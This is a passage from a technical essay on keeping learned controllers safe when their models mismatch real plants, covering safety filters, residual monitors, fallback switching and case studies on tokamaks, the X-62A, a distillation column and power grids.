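A safety filter can be designed by treating control as a game in which the controller chooses the input u and an opponent chooses the model errors d₁ and d₂, within limits that depend on the state. The value V(x) is the smallest distance to failure along the path from state x if both sides play as well as possible. Where V is positive, the controller can keep the plant safe over the chosen time, provided the real errors stay within the limits.

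Wang and colleagues set the error limits at three standard deviations of the predictions from an ensemble of five neural networks. Errors that all five networks share can exceed them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not reflect the real errors.

A simulated pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed safe region lay entirely inside the true one. A region computed from the ensemble's average prediction, without error terms, included unsafe states. Another method used a single error limit for all states, calibrated to cover 95% of cases, which was so wide that no state counted as safe.

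They also tested a small wheeled robot carrying a payload, after about ten minutes of recorded driving. The robot moved at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. The controller based on the average prediction let the robot leave the rectangle from both starting states tried. The controller with error terms kept it inside from two nearby starting states. There were few runs, and the two controllers started from different states. The method also does not scale well to plants with many state variables.

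### Exploring with a way back

A safe region computed from little data is small, and enlarging it means visiting states that the model does not yet describe well. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, do this with a Gaussian process whose error bands define a set of possible plants. Each exploration plan has to meet two requirements:

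- For every plant in the set, the plan respects all limits and ends in a known safe set.
- For at least one plant in the set, the plan passes through a state where the error band is wide.

The plan yields useful data even if the real plant never reaches that state. If the model is accurate along the whole path, the earlier bound on rollout errors limits how far the plant can stray from the prediction. If the plant strays further, it must have passed through a poorly modelled state.

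Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the plant respects all limits throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The proof assumes bounded noise and a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are. It also requires an initial safe set and a controller that keeps the plant inside that set whenever it starts there. The method can't discover a safe way of operating if every path to it leads through unsafe ones.

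Their practical version explores only as far as the task requires and replans without returning to the safe set each time, as long as a safe way back exists. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, its cumulative performance loss was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored before performing the task.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

All these guarantees end if the plant leaves the assumed set, for example after damage. A monitor can detect this from the residual, the difference between the measured and the predicted state:

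r(k) = x(k+1) − f̂(x(k), u(k))

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem prover to generate monitors that check whether an observed step fits the model used in the safety proof. If the check passes, the step provably fits that model. Their software starts with several candidate models, permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when a measurement contradicts it. The safety guarantee requires at least one of the candidates to be accurate.

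Dropping a model permanently can be a mistake if the plant changes again, as when the wind reverses. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the candidate models by their squared residuals over the last W steps. The filter enforces the barrier condition for the best model and for all others within a tolerance of it, so a model can return once it fits the recent data.

With this filter, a simulated quadrotor with an unknown payload and sudden wind reversals stayed safe and reached its goal from every random starting state. Other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in 0 to 88% of runs. AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested the filter on a small drone that abruptly released a payload and on a model racing car with varying tyre grip. Their guarantee holds only if the retained models include one whose prediction for h is at least as pessimistic as the real plant's behaviour.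 Nobody knows in advance what tolerance ensures this, so they chose the tolerance by testing.

Residuals have a blind spot, because an error in the modelled effect of the input hardly shows while the inputs are small.

An out-of-distribution detector instead checks whether the current state and input resemble the training data, using an estimate of data density or the disagreement within an ensemble. It can warn before the model makes a large error. For Lippi's robot joint, it could raise an alarm as soon as the angle passed 0.3 radians, the edge of the data. The residual doesn't reach five times the noise's standard deviation until about 0.93 radians, which is still well before the point of no return at 1.91. But the detector misses a broken propeller if the drone is flying at familiar speeds and angles, and it raises false alarms where the model extrapolates well.

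In industrial MPC, engineers also need to know which part of the model is wrong. A refinery controller may use models for dozens of input-output pairs, and retesting the plant to refit them all disturbs production. Large residuals alone don't show which model is faulty, or even that one is, because an unmeasured disturbance, such as a change in the raw material, also causes them. A correlation between the residuals and one input suggests a faulty model for that input, but feedback makes the inputs depend on disturbances too. Engineers therefore need to correlate the residuals with an added test signal instead.

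### How much time a monitor has

Take the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1, which is recoverable only while x is between −10 and 10. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that deviations halve without control, so the learned controller sends no input. A deviation of 1 then grows by 10% a step and reaches 10 after

ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24 steps

Detection, switching and any actuator delay all have to fit into this time. If commands take three steps to arrive, 21 steps remain. If the plant's deviation grew by 20% a step, it would reach the recovery limit, which would then be 5, in less than nine steps. A learned controller that pushes the wrong way leaves even less time. In the earlier example, the model with the wrong sign caused deviations to multiply by 3.2 at each step, so a deviation of 1 would pass 10 in two steps.

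The residual in this example is 0.6x. Suppose noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.5, independently at each step, and ignore the noise's effect on the state. An alarm at three standard deviations would go off falsely about once in 370 steps, or every four seconds at 100 steps per second. At five standard deviations, false alarms are about five hours apart. Averaging several residuals reduces the noise and allows a lower threshold, but an average over many steps still contains residuals from before the fault:

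| Residuals averaged | Threshold | Steps until alarm | Deviation at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 16 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 12 | 3.1 |

AL-Sunni and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their window length W. The best length depends on how fast the fault grows, which the designer has to guess.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, a way to use complex software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller normally runs the plant, and a decision module switches to a simple, well-tested controller when necessary. The "safety nets" that Rohrs and colleagues wanted for adaptive control included a backup of this kind.

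The fallback controller may be able to recover the plant from only some of the states in the recoverable set. Suppose the fallback for the plant above uses only half the actuator's range, because engineers have tested it only within that range. It can then bring x back only if x is below 5. If the monitor checks single residuals, it raises the alarm when x is 4.6. If the switch takes two more steps, x grows to 5.6 and the fallback fails, although the actuator's full range could still have saved the plant. If the monitor averages nine residuals instead, x is only 2.9 when the fallback takes over.

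A decision module can also switch to the fallback without waiting for an alarm. Before each command, it checks whether the fallback could still recover the plant afterwards under every model error it allows for, and switches immediately if not. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same principle by always keeping a safe way back.

The check depends on the accuracy of its model. Wang and colleagues tested this on their wheeled robot, using a main controller that drove straight ahead and a safety controller that took over at the edge of its computed safe region. When they computed the region from a textbook car model that ignored the payload, the safety controller took over too close to the boundary, and the robot eventually left the rectangle. With the learned model and its error limits, the safety controller took over earlier and kept the robot inside. In each case the safety controller came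 from the same model as the region, so the test doesn't separate the effect of late switching from that of poor steering afterwards.

Switching back also needs care, because alternating between two stable controllers can destabilise a plant. Suppose one closed loop has the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the other has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so deviations eventually die out under either controller. If the software changes controllers at every step, deviations grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Requiring a minimum time in each mode prevents this if that time is long enough for any temporary growth to die out.

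Some plants, such as slow vehicles, have an easy fallback because they can stop. An aircraft like the X-29 has no easy fallback, because any fallback controller must stabilise the aircraft through the same actuators and within the same available bandwidth.

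## Learned controllers on fusion devices, aircraft, power grids and process plants

Like the X-29, a tokamak has no easy fallback. It uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but also makes it unstable. Any uncorrected drift up or down grows until the plasma touches the wall and collapses, which is called a disruption. Tokamaks run in short pulses called shots, and research machines can often tolerate losing some of them. Fusion therefore provides an unusually detailed record of learned controllers on an unstable plant.

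### Keeping a policy away from known simulator errors

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to run the magnets of TCV, a Swiss research tokamak. Each policy read magnetic and current sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils, vessel and plasma, but not how heating redistributes pressure and current inside the plasma. It described those distributions with simple curves that had two free parameters. For most of the experiments, the team drew these parameters and the plasma's resistance at random for each training run, from ranges based on past shots. They also gave the simulated sensors and power supplies realistic delays.

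The team handled some known errors by "learned-region avoidance". If the simulated plasma entered a regime that the simulator described poorly, the reward fell or the run ended with a large penalty. The technique also worked for a hardware fault in which a TCV power supply can stick at zero output if the requested voltage is too low when a coil's current changes direction. The team penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage at each change of direction. Learned-region avoidance resembles the density limits of Kang and colleagues, except that the designers have to specify the regions to avoid, so it does not protect against errors nobody has noticed.

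On TCV, the policies worked without further tuning. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's boundary, against targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In the most unstable configuration, a vertical deviation would have doubled in about half a millisecond, or five control steps, without control. A policy whose only goals were to hold position and current produced a rounder plasma with no vertical instability, which also made model errors less dangerous.

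A conventional controller created every plasma, and the learned controller took over at a preset time. Degrave and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee freedom from disruptions, and they advise using a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

### Better in simulation, worse on the tokamak

A follow-up on the same machine shows how little a good simulation score can mean. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, first improved the training software and then reshaped the reward to favour precision. They measured the error in the plasma's boundary while each policy held a fixed shape:

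| Policy | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training and reshaped reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The first improvement carried over to the hardware. The second halved the error in simulation but raised the error on the hardware by 24%. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy tolerated this less well. Model exploitation would produce the same pattern, and so could chance, because each hardware figure comes from a single shot.

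They also trained a policy for a "snowflake", a shape with two nearby points where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section vanishes. The policy placed these points with an error of 0.27 centimetres in simulation and 1.74 on TCV, compared with 3.46 and 3.66 for an earlier policy. But vertical oscillations then grew on TCV, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74-centimetre error covers only the time before control was lost, much as Lippi's averages left out the runs that diverged.

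### Plasma pressure and constant offsets

On DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, the mismatch was in plasma pressure. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained their first policies in a simulation without external heating. The simulated plasmas cooled during each run, so the training covered mostly low pressures. In a strongly heated shot, one of these policies kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Across shots, the boundary error stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose.

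For the next policies, the team held the pressure constant within each training run and varied it widely between runs. The errors then no longer depended on pressure within the range they tested, and the average boundary error was usually below 1.2 centimetres. The vertical position of the field's crossing point was still off by about 4 centimetres, which they attribute to current near the plasma's edge that they had not varied in training.

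*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports a similar error, also in tests on DIII-D. In one shot, the crossing point was 6.91 centimetres from its target, compared with 2.76 in simulation. Neither simulator reproduced the larger error, so checking one against the other would not have revealed it. The plasma still kept its intended type of boundary throughout.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) addressed the vertical instability in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. Of 251 recent shots on this Chinese machine, 38% ended in disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. The team built a simulator from recorded shots and tested it with the machine's usual PID controller, which reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. For one shot, the simulated plasma tended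 to break away, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds. The simulation stayed bounded after the team multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added noise. Another shot needed a factor of 2.6. Because the team chose the factor separately for each shot, the agreement is only weak evidence that the simulator can predict a new shot.

They also tested a cheap remedy for constant errors. Suppose an unmodelled push d acts on the earlier one-state plant:

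x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + d

With u = −0.7x, the loop is stable but settles at 2d instead of zero. If the controller also adds up the error over time and corrects in proportion to the sum, the correction keeps changing until the error is zero. The sum reacts slowly, which reduces the stability margin.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues designed controllers on one reconstructed shot and tested them on another. A linear-quadratic regulator had a large offset and settled to within 5 millimetres only after they changed it to also respond to the accumulated error. The same change cut the learned policy's time-weighted error by 78%, to less than half that of the PID controller.

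On the tokamak, the learned policy took over only for set periods, such as 200 milliseconds in one shot, and the usual control system ran the rest of the shot. The policy kept the plasma stable during these periods in more than ten shots. In seven shots that the team calls representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the PID controller's, and it used less coil voltage.

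Learned components can also have a narrower role. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports tests on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade in which neural networks supplied quantities that a shape controller needs.

### Controllers trained inside a learned plasma model

Some plasma behaviour is too expensive to simulate from physics during training. One example is the tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often ending in a disruption. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a neural network fitted to past DIII-D shots. It predicts the plasma's normalised pressure β and a risk of tearing T, between 0 and 1, 25 milliseconds ahead. A second network learned to set the heating power and plasma shape, with the reward

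R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

so it gained from high pressure only while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold k.

The team tested three values of the threshold k on DIII-D. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its steady phase. At 0.2, the most cautious setting, it disrupted before then. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the heating, but the power was already at a lower limit. Engineers had set this limit to keep the plasma in a high-performance state and had not included it in training. The protective limit was therefore a source of mismatch, and the cautious policy reached it often because it kept reducing the power.

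Before the learned controller took over, every shot in the session but one had disrupted. Afterwards only two did, one of them after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. This is encouraging, but the team did not assign shots to the two groups at random, and the first group includes shots in which tearing began before the learned controller could act. In a further test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller lowered the estimated risk in 98.6% of the unstable ones. This result is less informative because the estimate came from the same model the controller had trained in.

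*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) also relied entirely on recorded data. The team fitted 25 neural networks to data from about 18,000 DIII-D shots and trained a policy to control how fast the plasma rotates at different depths. The networks learned from smooth profiles that analysts reconstruct after a shot, but the running policy received noisier live estimates from another network. A model trained on the live estimates learned poorly, so the team kept the smooth data and added random noise to the policy's measurements during training.

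In Sonker and colleagues' benchmark, the policy trained without a penalty for uncertainty had a tracking error of 29.5, compared with 84.6 for MOPO, which subtracts such a penalty. But the benchmark's plant was the average of the same 25 networks, so a policy that exploited an error common to all of them would score well. Sonker and colleagues later ran the policy on DIII-D and describe the results as promising.

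### A learned pilot in the X-62A

In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, for more than 17 hours in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams had trained the agents for air combat in simulators. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and gave no figures for them. The teams revised their software between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights.

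In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to head-on passes. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and the US Air Force says they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own software also monitors flight limits and returns control to the pilot if an experimental controller exceeds them.

The X-62A flights show that a policy trained in simulation can manoeuvre a real fighter within set limits. They are weaker evidence about model mismatch in the inner stabilising loop, because conventional flight-control software beneath the agent kept the aircraft stable.

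### A distillation column in Japan

The best-known case in the process industry involves a much slower plant, a distillation column. In early 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of the column for 35 days. The controller, which Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand. It had to keep the liquid level and product quality within limits while using as much waste heat as possible.

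Yokogawa trained the controller in a plant simulator and compared its decisions with past operating data before using it on the column. The controller worked through the plant's existing control system. After about a year of operation, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently. The companies reported that it handled seasonal temperature changes and cut steam use by 40%.

That comparison is with manual operation, not with a well-tuned MPC, so it does not show how much of the gain came from learning. Operators also have far more time to step in on the column than on a tokamak. The companies' announcements did not describe any mismatch in detail, but a year of changing weather tests distribution shift better than a few short trials do.

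### Grid failures that involved no learning

The main examples of model mismatch on power grids are well documented but, like the Gripen crash, involve conventional models rather than learned ones. Solar and wind farms feed the grid through inverters, power electronics whose software responds to disturbances within milliseconds. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused a fault on a transmission line, and almost 1,200 megawatts of solar power dropped out. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) found that inverters accounting for about 700 megawatts of the loss had misread the distorted voltage wave as a fall in the grid's frequency.

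Similar events followed, including two near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. NERC reviewed them and found that the plant models used in planning studies often failed to reproduce what the inverters had done. In May 2025 it issued an alert at its highest level, telling grid companies to take specific steps on inverter performance and modelling. A learned controller trained on the same plant models will reproduce their errors, although no such controller caused these failures.

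Researchers have tested learned grid controllers mostly in simulation. In *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions led by the French grid operator RTE, software agents reroute power through a simulated grid to prevent overloads. The simulator calculates a new steady state every few minutes of simulated time, so it leaves out the millisecond behaviour that can disconnect solar farms. A high score doesn't measure how well the agent would handle such an event.

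### From simulation to limited operation

Tests usually start in simulation, where a failure damages no equipment. The next step is a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the real control computer to a simulated plant. This can reveal slow code, wrong units or a delay in the electronics. Dobrokhodov and colleagues saw the bursting in their small aircraft's controller at this stage. On TCV, the policy had only 50 microseconds to compute each command, so Degrave and colleagues ran timing tests on every policy before using it. But the plant in a hardware-in-the-loop test is still a model, so the test can't reveal problems caused by anything the model leaves out.

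Many engineers then run the controller in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements but its commands do not reach the plant. This tests the sensors and shows whether the commands look reasonable. Shadow mode cannot reveal an instability like the one with P₂, which appears only when the learned controller closes the loop.

The first real closed-loop test therefore has to be small. Subbotin and colleagues tested their policies at the end of DIII-D shots, when a failure would not disturb other experiments. They began with half a second of control and left the standard fast vertical controller running, which could have hidden an error in the learned policy. In the next shot they extended the period to 3 seconds and switched the fast controller off while the learned policy was still running. Control quality stayed the same until the end of the shot.

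In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They warn that a model can become less accurate as the plant changes, and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The principles are general, written mainly from a security perspective, and do not specify how large a stability margin engineers should require.

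### The same controllers on three simulated cars

A simulation test also depends on which model plays the plant. Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, ran five controllers on three learned models of a small racing car, without retuning the controllers between models. They trained all three models on the same simulated driving data and tested them on a track absent from that data. The table gives lap times in seconds, first without disturbances and then with moderate ones, which include sensor noise, crosswind and a 20-millisecond steering delay:

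| Controller | Deep Pacejka Model | Deep Dynamics Model | Enhanced Physics Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 7.68 / 16.26 | 6.32 / 6.28 | 6.26 / 6.44 |
| Robust feedback rule | 9.34 / failed | 7.42 / 7.66 | 7.44 / 7.72 |
| Ordinary MPC | 6.00 / 6.14 | 5.88 / failed | 5.80 / 5.92 |
| Adaptive MPC | 7.00 / failed | 5.88 / 6.10 | 5.62 / 5.64 |
| Robust MPC | 6.84 / 7.22 | 6.74 / 7.08 | 6.64 / 6.80 |

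Adaptive MPC is the fastest controller on the team's Enhanced Physics Model, both without disturbances and with moderate ones. On the Deep Pacejka Model, it is a second slower than ordinary MPC when there are no disturbances, and it fails when they are moderate. Someone who had only one of these models could therefore choose the wrong controller for the car. A single failure can be bad luck, since ordinary MPC on the Deep Dynamics Model failed at one level of disturbance and then completed the next five, which were stronger. But adaptive MPC failed at eight of the 11 levels on the Deep Pacejka Model.

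The scoring also affects the comparison, because the average lap times count every failed run as 15 seconds. For adaptive MPC, these averages are 5.82 seconds on the Enhanced Physics Model, 8.80 on Deep Dynamics and 12.99 on Deep Pacejka. At the three levels where adaptive MPC finished on all the models, the averages are 5.71, 6.29 and 7.63 seconds, so most of the gap in the overall averages comes from the penalty. Tracking error, by contrast, can make a failed run look good. With moderate disturbances, the run with the smallest average sideways error among all 15 combinations failed to finish the lap.

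A deeper problem with using these results to judge the models is that, in the main tests, the MPC controllers plan with the same learned model that simulates the car. The Deep Pacejka Model's typical error in predicting how fast the car turns was 4.3 radians per second, compared with 0.004 for Deep Dynamics and 0.0002 for Enhanced Physics. Yet ordinary MPC completed nine of 11 runs with this model, because the planner and the simulated car shared the error.

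Ali and colleagues also ran a test in which the two models differed. The cars strayed further from the racing line and crossed the edge of the track, especially in tight bends. This test is closer to what happens on a real plant, although a learned model still simulated the car. The team plans to test the controllers on a physical car.

### Missing failures in the published record

Teams have more reason to publish a working controller than a failed one, and companies have even more. The failures in this section mostly come from papers that report an overall success. Tracey and colleagues reported the policy that did worse on hardware, and Seo and colleagues reported both of their disrupted shots, but a project that never produced a working controller might leave no paper. The published papers therefore show that learned controllers can work on these plants and some of the ways they fail,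 but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Papers that report successful control may present only part of their test results. Xing and colleagues give detailed comparisons for seven of more than ten shots. Subbotin and colleagues computed their error statistics from the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's operation, to exclude transients. But a badly matched controller is most likely to lose control of the plasma during a transient.

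One partial remedy is to record the prediction before the test, so that the team cannot adjust the simulator afterwards until it matches the result. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) uses this method for the delicate phase at the end of a shot, when operators shut the plasma down. To estimate a failure rate, teams would also have to publish every shot they attempted, including those in which the conventional controller had to take back control.
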